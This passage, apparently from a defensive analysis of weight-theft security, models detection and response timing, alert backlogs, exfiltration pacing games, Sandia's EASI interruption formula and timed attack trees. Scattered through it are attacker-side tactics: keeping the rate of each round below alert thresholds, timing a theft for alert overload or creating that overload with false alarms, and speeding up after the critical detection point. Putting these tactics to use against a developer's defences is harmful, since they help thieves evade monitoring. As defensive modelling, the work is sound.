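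Even perfect data on detection times would not show why some thefts are never detected. The paper on the statistical package *survextrap* points out that the same survival curve arises whether some people have no hazard at all or everyone's hazard fades towards zero. The thief's odds for a given theft length are the same either way. But the remedy is a new sensor if none covers the thief's route, and keeping logs longer or searching them sooner if the traces fade.

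### Irregular responses

Response times vary widely too. *How Good is Your Data?* (2019) found response times between 2 and 325 minutes in 52 records of security incidents. Such variation can help or harm the defender, depending on the attack.

In the one-stage example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, where harm takes 50 seconds on average and detection 10, variation in response time helped the defender. An exponential response averaging 30 seconds prevented 52.1% of attacks, compared with 45.7% for a fixed 30-second response. This is because a one-stage attack is most likely to cause harm in the first few seconds after detection; later on, it may already have done so. For example, a response that takes 5 or 55 seconds, equally often, also averages 30 seconds. Of the attacks detected before harm occurs, the 5-second response is in time for 90.5% and the 55-second response for 33.3%.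 The average is 61.9%, compared with 54.9% for the fixed response.

Against an attack of fixed length, variation in response time hurts a defender who is usually in time, because it mainly adds late responses. If the harm always comes after exactly 50 seconds, the fixed 30-second response prevents 86.5% of attacks and the exponential one only 72.0%. Variation helps when the defender is usually too late. If the harm comes after 25 seconds, the fixed response never prevents it, while the exponential one does 38.9% of the time.

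A weight theft with several stages lies between these cases. When detection time is exponential with a mean of 10 days, the five-stage thief succeeds with probability 0.649 if the response always takes 5 days, and 0.618 if the response time is exponential with the same mean. Variable response times help the defender slightly here because the defender is usually too late.

Responses can also fail, for instance when the defender locks one stolen account and the thief keeps using another. If a share r of responses never contain the thief, the minimum chance of theft rises from q to q + (1 − q)r. With q at 20% and r at 10%, the minimum is 28%.

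### Backlogs that delay both detection and response

T_D runs until the defender recognises the intrusion, so an unread alert does not yet count as a detection. If the analysts who read alerts also investigate and contain intrusions, a backlog lengthens both T_D and T_R, and the two delays are no longer independent.

Suppose detection takes 5 days in quiet periods and 15 in busy ones, while response takes 1 day or 9, with each value equally likely. If the two vary independently, the total delay is 6, 14, 16 or 24 days. If a backlog slows both together, it is either 6 or 24. A theft that needs 20 days then succeeds half the time instead of a quarter of the time, while one that needs 10 days succeeds half the time instead of three quarters. The MTTD is 10 days and the MTTR is 5 in both cases, but the backlog helps the slower thief because it makes the 24-day delay more common.

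Backlogs are common because real attacks are rare among alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to true attacks. It also defines an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. A theft that triggers only such alerts counts towards q, even though the sensors worked.

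More sensitive sensors can slow the defence down because they produce more alerts. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random and one team handles them one at a time, each taking an exponentially distributed time. The average time in days from arrival to completion is 1/(c − a), where c is the number of alerts the team can handle per day and a is the number that arrive. For a team that can handle 100 alerts a day, this is 72 minutes with 80 arrivals, almost 5 hours with 95 and a full day with 99. At 100 or more, the backlog grows without limit. A new sensor that raises the alarm an hour earlier but adds 15 alerts a day could easily delay containment.

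Short periods of overload can also be invisible in the average load. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes overload to the timing of alerts rather than their content. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, likewise argue that mean patch times don't reflect the bursts and backlogs in security work. A thief could exploit this by waiting for a busy week, or by setting off false alarms to create one.

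A separate queue for the most important cases would weaken the link. Stucke estimated that reserving about a quarter of Apache's capacity for critical issues would cut their mean time in the system to 137.5 days, compared with an observed mean of 265. The estimate comes from a model, and nobody tried the change. But a small team could similarly handle alerts from the few servers that hold weights, so that those alerts don't wait behind all the others.

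### Speed and stealth

A thief who tries passwords faster, or sends more data per hour, finishes sooner but may be easier to detect. In that case, the general expression has to use the detection curve for the speed the thief has chosen.

Suppose a theft takes time T₀ at normal speed and T₀/v at v times that speed, and the detection rate is λv^k. The exponent k measures how quickly noise grows with speed. The thief's total exposure is the detection rate multiplied by the duration:

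λv^k × T₀/v = λT₀v^(k−1).

The probability of finishing undetected is e raised to minus this exposure. If k = 1, the detection rate is proportional to speed and v cancels out. A thief who goes twice as fast is twice as likely to be noticed in any hour but is there for half as many hours. This happens if every action carries the same risk of raising an alarm and the theft needs a fixed number of actions. Speed also makes no difference when stages have random lengths, because μ and λ rise by the same factor and μ/(μ + λ) does not change.

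With λ = 0.1 per day and T₀ = 10 days, the thief's chances are as follows:

| Growth of noise with speed | Half speed (20 days) | Normal speed (10 days) | Double speed (5 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 0.135 | 0.368 | 0.607 |
| Flatter than proportional (k = 0.5) | 0.243 | 0.368 | 0.493 |
| Proportional (k = 1) | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Steeper than proportional (k = 2) | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.135 |

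A thief does better by moving quickly if noise grows less than proportionally with speed, and by moving slowly if it grows more than proportionally. In the second case, slowing the thief down may not help the defender at all, since a careful thief would have gone slowly anyway.

These figures assume an instant response. If the response takes a full day, working faster helps the thief even when the detection rate rises in proportion to speed, because stealing faster doesn't speed up the response. The thief's chance of success is then 0.407 at normal speed, 0.449 at double speed and 0.607 at five times normal speed. At ten times normal speed, the theft takes one day and always succeeds, even if it is detected.

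Moving slowly carries its own risk if the defender might find even an inactive intruder, for example in a routine audit. Suppose that this risk is 0.02 per day and that the thief's activity adds 0.08v² per day, where v is speed relative to normal. The thief's best speed is then half of normal, at which the two risks are equal. The theft takes 20 days and succeeds with probability 0.449. At a quarter of normal speed, the probability falls to 0.368, the same as at normal speed.

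### A thief who chooses how long to take

Caulfield (2025), in *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game*, models this choice for an attacker who is already inside and whom the defender can detect only through the outgoing data. To steal data of size D, the attacker chooses a route through the network and a number of rounds, n, and sends D/n in each round. Normal traffic on each link varies around a known mean. The defender sets an alert threshold for each link, in standard deviations above that mean, and any alert on the attacker's route ends the theft at once. The chance of getting through a round undetected is the product, over the links on the route, of the probability that normal traffic plus D/n stays below the threshold.

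Sending the data more slowly lowers the chance of an alert in each round, but never to zero, because normal traffic sometimes crosses the threshold by itself. The resulting inspection finds the thief, and more rounds mean more of these accidental alerts.

Caulfield counts every piece of data that gets out as a gain for the attacker, but a thief of weights needs nearly all of it. The same formula gives the chance of a complete copy if every round has to succeed. On Caulfield's route through the desktop computers, with 20 units of data and both thresholds fixed at three standard deviations, a complete copy succeeds 6% of the time over 100 rounds, 18% over 240 and 3% over 1,000. About 240 rounds is best for the thief. At that pace, an attacker who values partial copies would get 9.5 of the 20 units out on average, so needing a complete copy makes the theft much harder.

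When both sides choose their strategies, Caulfield's attacker expects to steal only about 1.1 of the 20 units. The defender could reduce the loss further with lower thresholds, but would then have to carry out more inspections after false alarms. As the amount of data grows, the attacker takes longer and keeps the rate roughly constant, because the rate triggers the alerts. A thief who needs all the data is therefore less likely to succeed when there is more of it. In the fixed-threshold example, doubling the data doubles the best duration and squares the chance of success, which falls from about 18% to 3%.

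Irregular traffic helps the attacker, who can send data faster and can expect to get more of it out. The defender does best to set tighter thresholds on the links with the steadiest traffic. Servers that hold weights and do little else would suit such thresholds.

The game favors the defender by assuming that every alert on the attacker's route stops the theft. As Caulfield notes, real defenders may dismiss many alerts as false, which gives the thief more time. Another assumption favors the attacker, because the monitor checks each round separately, without considering earlier rounds. Over the best 240-round theft, the 20 extra units amount to about 6.5 standard deviations of the total traffic on the final link, provided that the rounds vary independently and the defender knows the true mean. A monitor that added up the traffic across rounds would probably detect a theft that looked unremarkable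 in each one.

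## Nuclear security's calculation of timely detection

Two decades before Schwartau published his formula, engineers at Sandia Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons for the US government, were using pocket calculators to model the race between intruders and guards. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a method for estimating the probability that guards at a nuclear site can reach intruders before they finish a theft or an act of sabotage. Sandia's first models had simulated whole attacks on a computer, including the gunfights. These models ran too slowly to cover every way into a site, according to *Safeguards Methodology Development History* (Chapman, Bennett and colleagues, 1979). EASI leaves out the fighting and reduces the rest to a formula. Sandia still assigned exercises on it in 2011.

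### From an alarm to an arrival

To use EASI, an analyst chooses one path to the target and divides it into tasks, such as climbing a fence or cutting through a door. Each task has a mean duration and a standard deviation, which measures how much the duration varies. Each sensor has a probability of detecting the intruder, and the alarm has a separate probability of reaching the guards. The guards' response time also has a mean and a standard deviation. EASI uses these inputs to calculate the probability of interruption, P(I).

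When an alarm sounds, the guards arrive in time if the intruder's remaining time, T_A − T_D, is longer than T_R. Unlike the constant-rate models, EASI gives each sensor one chance to detect the intruder, at a particular place, so lingering between sensors carries no risk. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) points out that an undetected intruder can in theory spend as long as they like on each step.

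Let A₁ be the probability that the first sensor detects the intruder and the alarm reaches the guards, and let G₁ be the probability that guards who receive this alarm arrive in time. With three sensors, the formula that Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, derive is

P(I) = A₁G₁ + (1 − A₁)A₂G₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)A₃G₃.

Each term covers the case in which a particular alarm is the first to reach the guards. Later alarms make no difference because the guards are already on their way.

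To find G for a given alarm, EASI treats the remaining tasks and the response as independent and normally distributed. The guards' margin is the intruder's remaining time minus the response time. Its mean, m, is the sum of the remaining tasks' means minus the mean response time. Its variance, s², is the sum of all the variances, including that of the response, because uncertainty about either side makes the margin less certain. The margin is then normally distributed too, and the guards are in time if it is positive:

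G = Φ(m/s).

Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. If the mean margin is zero, G is 50%, and if it is one standard deviation above zero, G is 84%. The 1978 calculator programs approximated Φ(m/s) as 1/(1 + e^(−1.7m/s)), with an error of at most about 0.01.

### A saboteur's path

In Bennett and Sasser's first example, a saboteur gets through a fence in 2 minutes, crosses open ground in another 2, and breaks through a locked outer door in 3. The saboteur then takes half a minute to go down a corridor, 3 minutes to get through a locked inner door, and 6 seconds to reach the target. A camera has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur halfway across the open ground. Each door has a sensor that detects 97% of intruders, but only once they are through. Alarms reach the guards 90% of the time, and the guards take 4 minutes on average to respond, with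 a standard deviation of about 10 seconds.

| Sensor | Alarm reaches guards (A) | Time the saboteur still needs | Guards arrive in time (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.27 | 7.6 minutes | Nearly 1 |
| Outer door | 0.873 | 3.6 minutes | 0.128 |
| Inner door | 0.873 | 0.1 minutes | Nearly 0 |

At the outer door, the mean margin is −0.4 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.355 minutes, so the guards are usually a little late. The probability of interruption is 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.873 × 0.128, or 0.352. The sensor on the inner door adds almost nothing to this probability, even though it almost always works.

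Bennett and Sasser then improved the camera and halved the response time. The same formula gives the effect of moving the inner-door sensor to the fence or strengthening one of the barriers.

| Change | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|
| None | 0.352 |
| Fence takes 2 minutes longer | 0.352 |
| Camera detects 80% of intruders instead of 30% | 0.751 |
| Guards take 2 minutes instead of 4 | 0.907 |
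| Inner door takes 2 minutes longer | 0.907 |
| Inner-door sensor moves to the fence | 0.918 |

Moving one sensor helps more than any other change in the table, although it adds no equipment. An outdoor sensor may be less reliable, since animals and weather can interfere with it. But even if it detected only half of all intruders at the fence, the probability of interruption would be 0.643.

Slowing the saboteur at the inner door has the same effect as speeding up the guards, because only the margin between the saboteur's finish and the guards' arrival matters. A stronger fence doesn't help, because the saboteur crosses it before reaching any sensor. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook, likewise starts the race when a sensor triggers and uses barriers to add time after that. If detection instead occurred at a constant rate, a stronger fence would help, because the defender could notice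 the saboteur climbing it.

### The critical detection point

*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), part of a Sandia National Laboratories training course, defines the critical detection point as the last sensor at which the guards' response time is shorter than the time the intruder still needs. An analyst finds it by adding up the intruder's task times backwards from the end of the path until the total exceeds the response time. If all times are fixed, the probability of interruption is the chance that an alarm gets through at or before this point.

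For the saboteur, the critical detection point is the camera. The outer door's alarm comes 24 seconds too late, so a calculation with fixed times would exclude it and give 0.27 instead of 0.352. The difference comes from the few occasions when the saboteur is slow or the guards are quick. Rivera and colleagues note that the critical detection point becomes less clear when times vary, because an alarm can be in time on one day and too late on another.

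Variation can also hurt the defender. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), an exercise, a saboteur needs another 164 seconds to finish after the critical detection point. The guards take 146 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 44. If these times were fixed, the probability of interruption would be 0.78, but EASI gives 0.54 because guards with an average of only 18 seconds to spare are often late.

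The critical detection point moves when the site changes. If the guards in the exercise respond in 90 seconds, the point moves one step closer to the target, to the doors of the reactor building, and the probability of interruption rises to 0.88. Two more minutes of delay at the target move the point to the last door and raise the probability to 0.99. Adding a sensor to the inner fence after that makes no visible difference to the probability.

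Rivera and colleagues suggest that the best attack for an intruder who knows where the critical detection point is may be to move quietly until that point and then as fast as possible, since alarms no longer matter after it. In the earlier calculations of speed and stealth, the thief had to choose one pace for the whole theft. Being able to switch gives the thief an advantage, which defenders can reduce by keeping the point secret or varying it.

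Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, object that EASI fixes the critical detection point in one place. The criticism is fair for the fixed-time calculation, but Bennett and Sasser's formula adds up the chances of interruption after every alarm without locating the point. Ozkutuk and Chirayath simulated 100,000 attacks on a fictional research institute for each combination of strategy and insider help. Guards interrupted 86% of intruders who chose their route at random and 83% of those who knew the site's layout and its critical detection point. The latter figure fell to 81% if an insider disabled a sensor on the informed intruder's path, and to 77% if the insider instead removed a barrier's delay. In their later paper, *Stochastic, multi-path vulnerability assessment of a physical protection system* (2026), they found that letting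 the point move gives a wider spread of results than fixing it.

### A thief has to get out again

Theft takes longer than sabotage because the thief must leave with the material after reaching it. Bennett and Sasser's second example is a theft at a similar site. The thief needs 5 minutes to get through the inner door, then collects the material and walks out past two more sensors. An alarm at the outer door leaves 9.2 minutes, compared with 3.6 in the first example. This is more than enough for a 4-minute response, and the probability of interruption is 0.910.

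EASI tests only the path the analyst chooses. According to the International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a typical facility has hundreds of routes to a target. If a thief can leave by a different route, the number of combinations is the square of that. Sandia therefore wrote programs to search for the path with the lowest probability of interruption, and judged a site by that path. The search covers only the paths on the map of the site, so a door missing from the map could make the site look safer than it is.

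### How long a barrier holds

EASI's results depend on the delay times that the analyst enters. References such as Sandia's *The Barrier Technology Handbook* list such times, which come largely from tests in which people break through real barriers. In June 1978, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent the handbook to every company that held or wanted a licence for an American power reactor.

*Risk-Informed Access Delay Timeline Development* (Osborn, Brooks and Thompson, 2021) describes how these tests work. The testers are usually experts with the tools. They often attack a barrier first without knowing its design, and then again after engineers have pointed out its weakest parts. Many tests are expensive because they destroy the barrier, and Rivera and colleagues report that budgets often allow six repetitions or fewer. Testers get faster with practice, while a real intruder usually has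 one attempt. There was no standard test procedure, and old records rarely show how skilled the testers were.

Analysts commonly reduced each set of tests to one low figure, such as half the average time, and added these figures up along the path. They deliberately chose low figures to make it less likely that anyone would declare a weak site secure. But the total becomes more conservative with each added task. If an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of matching the low figure for a single task, the chance of doing so on all of five independent tasks is one in 100,000.

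The total also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. Rivera and colleagues give the example of blasting through a wall, which an analyst could count as one task or six, from setting the explosives to clearing the hole. Six low figures can add up to much less than one low figure for the whole job. Long, complicated attacks therefore look quicker than they are, and a site may spend its money on stopping an attack that would almost never go as planned.

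To show the size of the problem, they used real test data for a path with seven barriers and 28 tasks. The average times added up to 3,227 seconds, or 54 minutes, and the traditional worst case was half that, 27 minutes. Their statistical estimate had a median of 58 minutes and gave the intruder a 2.5% chance of finishing within 38 minutes. If detection were immediate and guards always took 35 minutes, the guards would almost always arrive in time, but the site would fail the traditional test.

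There was also a 2.5% chance that the attack would take more than about four hours. That figure partly reflects the small number of tests, so a site should not count on such delays. One barrier accounted for 71% of the average total time, and an error in its tests would matter more than errors in all the others.

The 2013 study used Bayesian statistics, which start from an estimate, often an expert's, and revise it as test results come in. In one illustration, an initial estimate of 30 for a task's duration fell to 16.1 after ten tests that averaged 15, but only to 24.1 after a single test. A developer that can run only a few realistic exercises against its own network could estimate stage times the same way, provided it kept in mind how much the result still depended on expert judgment.

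Osborn and colleagues added the chance that an intruder fails at a task altogether, for instance because a tool breaks. Their method treats expert opinion as a few imaginary trials and adds them to the real ones. If experts put an intruder's chance of success at 75%, an analyst might count this as 1.5 successes in two trials. If testers then succeed in two of six real trials, the estimate becomes 3.5 out of 8, or 44%.

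This replaces one kind of compounding with another. Osborn and colleagues give the example of a path with 60 tasks, where one expert thinks the intruder has a 99% chance of completing each task and another thinks 95%. The experts hardly disagree about any single task, but their estimates give the whole attack a 55% and a 5% chance of success, respectively. With five tasks, the figures would be 95% and 77%. Osborn and colleagues therefore warn against splitting tasks unnecessarily. The same applies to a model of weight theft with dozens of stages, where slightly underestimating the intruder's chance at each stage could make the developer look far safer than it is.

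### Interruption is not neutralisation

Guards who arrive in time still have to stop the intruder. In Sandia's terms, interruption means that enough guards arrive, early enough, to make the intruder break off and deal with them. Neutralisation means that the guards then gain complete physical control, so that the intruder is dead, captured or in flight. The effectiveness of the whole system is the product of the two probabilities:

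P(E) = P(I) × P(N).

If guards interrupt 90% of attacks and win 80% of the fights that follow, they stop 72% of attacks. Chapman and colleagues describe a separate Sandia model, BATLE, which estimated P(N), the probability that the guards win the fight, from the weapons, cover, training and reinforcements on each side. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* still covers the analysis of interruption separately from the analysis of the fight.

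The second probability can depend on the first, because two guards who arrive with seconds to spare may do worse than ten who have had time to take up positions. Sandia's 2007 course said that analysts would normally simulate the specific attack to find P(E), but the course had no time for that and used a shortcut it described as "now-discredited".

If someone stealing weights can switch to another account, locking one stolen account is only an interruption. Containment is closer to neutralisation. A developer that measures T_R only up to the first blocked account will therefore overestimate its chances of stopping the theft.

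### From walls to networks

EASI's arithmetic would work just as well for a computer network, but the inputs are much harder to obtain. A concrete wall takes time to get through even if the intruder knows how it was built, but someone who knows of a flaw in a login page's software may get past it in a second, even if it has held for years. The equivalent for Bennett and Sasser's saboteur would be a key that opened both doors instantly. The camera's alarm would then leave only 1.6 minutes for a 4-minute response, and the probability of interruption would be almost zero even if every sensor and every alarm worked perfectly.

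An attacker can also look for a flaw beforehand on their own copy of the software, where the defender has no sensors, and so do the hard work before the race begins. Tests of the network with known methods are weak evidence of how long it would delay an attacker with a new one.

Response times are less predictable too. Guards can rehearse the drive to a building, and Ozkutuk and Chirayath cite Sandia tests in which the standard deviation of guards' response time was about 30% of the mean. Response times in the security incidents mentioned earlier varied far more, which makes a normal distribution a poor choice for them, though it is reasonable for guards. With a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 29, as in the earlier lognormal example, a normal distribution would make 37% of response times negative.

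Detection is the best-measured part of a nuclear site's security, because testers can walk past a sensor hundreds of times without damaging it. On a network, an intruder with a stolen password may look like an employee and never trigger an alarm, and a sensor's success against familiar attacks may not carry over to new ones. But networks keep logs, which EASI leaves out, so a defender who misses an intruder at the first server can still find the traces a week later. When an intruder spends a long time searching a network, a daily detection rate is therefore more realistic than a single chance of detection at each barrier.

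Alarms on a network are also less independent than in the 1978 formula, which gives each new alarm a fresh chance of reaching the guards. Rivera and colleagues restate EASI so that communication either works for the whole attack or fails for all of it, which lowers the probability of interruption in the 1978 theft example from 0.910 to 0.874. The later version seems closer to how a security team works, because an analyst who has dismissed one alarm about an account as a mistake will probably dismiss the next.

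The copying stage fits EASI best, because no software flaw can remove its minimum time as long as the limit on the link itself holds. It also corresponds to the thief's exit from the building in a physical theft. If copying takes at least 20 hours and containment takes 2, the critical detection point is 18 hours into the copying, and any earlier alarm leaves enough time for containment.

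## Attack trees and simulations with an active defender

EASI tests one path at a time, and the only response it models is guards arriving. An intruder on a computer network can try several routes at once, and the defender can lock an account, cut a connection or rebuild a server. Attack trees are diagrams of these routes, and later versions add the defender's actions and the time each step takes. Simulations run the attack and response thousands of times and count the outcomes.

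An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal at the top and divides it into smaller goals, down to leaves that stand for single actions. At an AND gate, the attacker must complete every branch, while at an OR gate any one branch is enough. The security expert Bruce Schneier introduced attack trees in 1999.

Suppose a developer encrypts its weights, so that a thief needs both the file and the key. The thief can copy the file by using a stolen password, which has a 30% chance of working, or through an unpatched program, which has a 20% chance. Stealing the key has a 25% chance of success. If the actions are independent, the OR gate gives a chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, of copying the file. The AND gate multiplies this by 25%, for an 11% chance of stealing both the file and the key.

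The tree doesn't show whether the thief would need a day or a year, or what would happen if the defender noticed halfway through.

### Adding order and time

Engineers at EDF, the French electricity company, had a similar problem with diagrams of how power stations fail, and they solved it with the Boolean logic driven Markov process. *Beyond attack trees* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010) adapted this method to security. The method keeps the AND and OR gates but gives each attack step a constant rate of success. It also adds triggers, arrows that start one part of the tree only when another part has succeeded.

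The example is an attack on a server that employees reach by telephone. The attacker first dials numbers until a modem answers, which takes 28 hours on average. The attacker then tries, in parallel, to guess a password by brute force (2.8 hours on average), talk someone into revealing one (55 hours), and find and then exploit a software flaw (2.8 hours for each step).

The attacker needs about 30 hours on average and has a 55% chance of finishing within a day. The dialling takes up 93% of the average time, and every route depends on it. Brute force straight after the dialling accounts for almost half of the successes, but blocking it completely would add only about 3 hours to the average, because the attacker would usually get in through a software flaw instead. Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou leave the rates to the analyst's judgment.

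### Four moments of detection

Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou distinguish four times when a defender can detect an attack step: when it starts, while it is under way, when it succeeds, and afterwards. The constant-rate formulas cover detection while a step is under way. The door sensors in Bennett and Sasser's example react when the saboteur gets through, and in Lohn's work a defender can still discover broken defences afterwards.

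Whether speed helps the thief depends on when the defender can detect the theft. In the theft with five stages of random length, averaging 2 days each, a constant detection rate of 0.1 per day gives the thief a 0.402 probability of finishing unnoticed. The probability is the same if the defender instead has a one-in-six chance of noticing each stage as it starts and no chance later. If the thief works twice as fast without becoming easier to notice, the probability rises to 0.621 under the constant detection rate but stays at 0.402 when detection is possible only at the start of each stage. Working faster therefore helps the thief against a search of the network every few days, but not against an alarm on every new login to a server that holds weights.

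In the original version of the method, detection stopped the attack. Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou described an extension that records whether the defender has detected the attacker. In this extension, detection can change the rates of the attack steps or the structure of the tree, so the defender can slow the attacker without stopping the attack.

In the five-stage theft, the thief succeeds with probability 0.618 when the mean response time is 5 days. If the defender reacts to detection by immediately making everyone log in more often, and this halves the thief's pace, the probability falls to 0.518, even though full containment still takes 5 days on average. Halving the mean response time would have exactly the same effect, because a detected thief's chances depend only on the ratio of the stage rate to the response rate. A simple restriction that a developer can impose within minutes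 may therefore reduce the risk as much as a much faster investigation would.

### Detection and mitigation as leaves

*Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga, 2015) includes the defender's actions in the attack tree. Besides attack leaves, the tree has countermeasures, each consisting of a detection leaf and a mitigation leaf, which correspond to T_D and T_R. Mitigation begins only after detection succeeds.

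Every leaf takes an exponentially distributed time. To find its rate, an analyst estimates the probability p that the action succeeds within a time t, and solves 1 − e^(−λt) = p:

λ = −ln(1 − p)/t.

Here λ is the rate of any leaf, not only detection. For the encrypted weights, suppose the earlier probabilities apply to one day, and the defender has a 20% chance of detecting the theft within a day and a 50% chance of completing the mitigation within a day of detection.

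| Leaf | Chance within a day | Rate per day | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy file with stolen password | 30% | 0.357 | 2.8 days |
| Copy file through unpatched program | 20% | 0.223 | 4.5 days |
| Steal key | 25% | 0.288 | 3.5 days |
| Detect theft | 20% | 0.223 | 4.5 days |
| Mitigate after detection | 50% | 0.693 | 1.4 days |

If timing is ignored, the countermeasure works with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and the theft succeeds with probability 0.11 × 0.9, or 9.9%. When timing is included, the defender contains only 5.8% of intrusions within the first day, because mitigation can't start until the intrusion is detected. The thief gets both the file and the key within a day, before containment, 10.7% of the time.

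The difference is bigger if both sides continue until the theft or the containment is complete, and the thief then wins 63% of the time. The theft takes 4 days on average, while detection and mitigation together take 5.9 days. The theft is faster because the thief has two ways of copying the file, with a combined rate of 0.580 per day, and looks for the key at the same time.

If the thief could start looking for the key only after copying the file, the theft would take 5.2 days on average and its chance of success would fall to 54%. A developer might enforce this order by keeping all information about the key's location on the server that holds the file. Kumar and colleagues left order-enforcing gates for future work, but a trigger in a Boolean logic driven Markov process would also enforce the order.

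They tried their method on an existing tree for an attack by a malicious insider, with leaf probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25% and a time frame of 10 hours. The countermeasures slowed the attacker, who was still certain to succeed eventually. If containment ended the race for good, the attacker's probability of success would level off below 100%, as it does at 63% for the encrypted weights.

The conversion from p to λ can also be misleading, because it turns every step that blocks some attackers into one that only delays them. If an action has a 25% chance of success in 10 hours, the formula gives it a 94% chance in 100 hours, even if the expert meant that only one attacker in four has the necessary tool. The formula also implies that the defender eventually detects every intrusion, even one that no sensor covers. An analyst could avoid both errors by first deciding at random whether an action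 is possible at all, and then how long it takes.

### Choosing a response

An attack-defence tree can also serve as a list of instructions, with a response for each step the attacker might take. Caiazzi, Iannucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *From attack trees to timed stochastic games* that this leaves the defender one move behind. In their example, three entry points lead to the same intermediate goal. Blocking one entry point costs 1 unit, and blocking the intermediate goal costs 2. A defender following the instructions would block whichever entry point the attacker had reached, and the attacker could then try another.

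Suppose the attacker moves on to a new entry point with probability p after each block. Responding to each entry separately costs 1 + p + p² on average, so blocking the intermediate goal is cheaper if p is above about 0.62. The tree contains the costs but not p, so the defender cannot choose between these responses from the tree alone.

Caiazzi and colleagues wrote a program, Panacea, that turns an attack-defence tree into a timed stochastic game, in which two opponents choose actions that take time and have partly random results. Other software then works out the best strategies. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting defence never costs more in total than fixed responses to each step, and that ignoring time leads analysts to underestimate the cost of defending. In their experiments, changing the duration of a single action could completely change both sides'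 strategies.

This could happen in a weight theft. Suppose a thief will finish copying in 3 hours, and locking the thief out for good takes 4. A limit on outgoing data takes 10 minutes to set up and delays the thief by 2 hours. A defender who starts with the lockout finishes an hour too late, but one who sets the limit first finishes after 4 hours and 10 minutes, with 50 minutes to spare. If the copying had 5 hours left, the defender could skip the limit and avoid slowing down legitimate users.

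The computation needed for this kind of planning grows quickly with the size of the tree. If each node is either reached or not, 12 nodes have 4,096 combinations and 30 have more than a billion, but Caiazzi and colleagues found that memory use was manageable for medium to large trees. The defender also has to estimate the costs and durations, and the quality of the best plan depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

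### Cohen's figures for response delay

In *Simulating Cyber Attacks, Defenses, and Consequences*, Cohen (1999) used scores of processors to run millions of simulated attacks. He varied the attackers' profiles, the defender's strength, and the detection and reaction times.

*Operational Characteristics of an Automated Intrusion Response System* (Papadaki, Furnell and colleagues, 2003) reports his results for skilled attackers, with time measured from detection to response.

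| Response delay | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | Almost never, against a skilled administrator |
| 10 hours | 80% |
| 20 hours | 95% |
| 30 hours | Always, whatever the administrator's skill |

These figures are close to those for a single exponential stage. If a detected attacker needs another 6.2 hours on average to finish, the chance of success is 80% after 10 hours, 96% after 20 and 99% after 30. The defender would then have to respond within 4.3 hours to stop half of the attacks, and within about 40 minutes to stop 90%. If the attacker instead had two stages of equal average length left, and the chance of success after 10 hours were still 80%, it would be 98% after 20 hours.

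The number of hours depends on how fast the simulated attackers work, so a developer should not treat 10 or 30 hours as a standard for real intrusions. Papadaki and colleagues used the success rates to argue for automated responses, but did not give the attack times behind them. Cohen discussed how sensitive his results were to the parameters, but he discussed validation only briefly.

### GPLADD and the value of late detection

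Sandia, where EASI originated, also developed GPLADD, a model of attacks on computer systems. Outkin, Schulz and colleagues (2021) use it in *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* to follow an attacker from a phishing email to the controllers of a power grid. The attacker needs someone to open a link that installs malicious software. The software finds the address of an engineer's workstation, reports back to the attacker, moves to the workstation and looks for the controllers. The attack reaches its final state, "Ready", once the software finds at least one controller.

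In each simulated hour, the attacker may advance, stay put or return to the start. Detection at any point ends the attempt immediately, and the attacker then sends another email. Containment therefore delays the attacker but never ends the campaign.

Outkin and colleagues took the probabilities for this version from published research and expert opinion. An attempt has about a 4% chance of reaching Ready undetected. Their table implies that the attacker needs 25 attempts on average, which take about 100 hours altogether. An attacker who reaches Ready has a 5% chance of being detected each hour and so stays there for 20 hours on average.

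Outkin and colleagues measured the defender's performance by the share of time the attacker spends in Ready, where it can strike at any moment. They found that better detection in Ready reduced this share the most. They attribute this to the attacker spending most of its time there, but their table implies a share of only about 17%, less than for any of the first three states. The low detection rate in Ready is a better explanation. Raising that rate from 5% to 10% per hour halves the attacker's stay there and cuts the share to 9%, while the same 5-point increase during the search for the controllers cuts the share only to 15%.

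For a theft of weights, Ready would be the point at which copying begins. Late detection would then matter only if the copying takes long enough for it to work. With Outkin and colleagues' probabilities, the thief needs the following number of attempts, on average, to obtain a complete copy:

| Detection | Copying takes 1 hour | Copying takes 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 27 | 43 |
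| 5 points higher during the last search | 30 | 48 |
| 5 points higher during copying | 28 | 73 |

If copying takes 10 hours, the developer gains far more from watching the outgoing data more closely than from better detection during the search for the right server. If it takes an hour, better detection during the search is slightly more valuable. Slowing the copying therefore also makes the sensors that watch it more valuable. But Outkin and colleagues warn against relying on detection in the last state, because the defender has no further chance if it fails.

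#### Detection rates from product tests

The second version of the model replaces the expert estimates with test results. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used. In 2018 MITRE began testing commercial detection products by imitating known hacking groups. Outkin and colleagues used the results for one group, APT3. Those tests covered products from twelve vendors.

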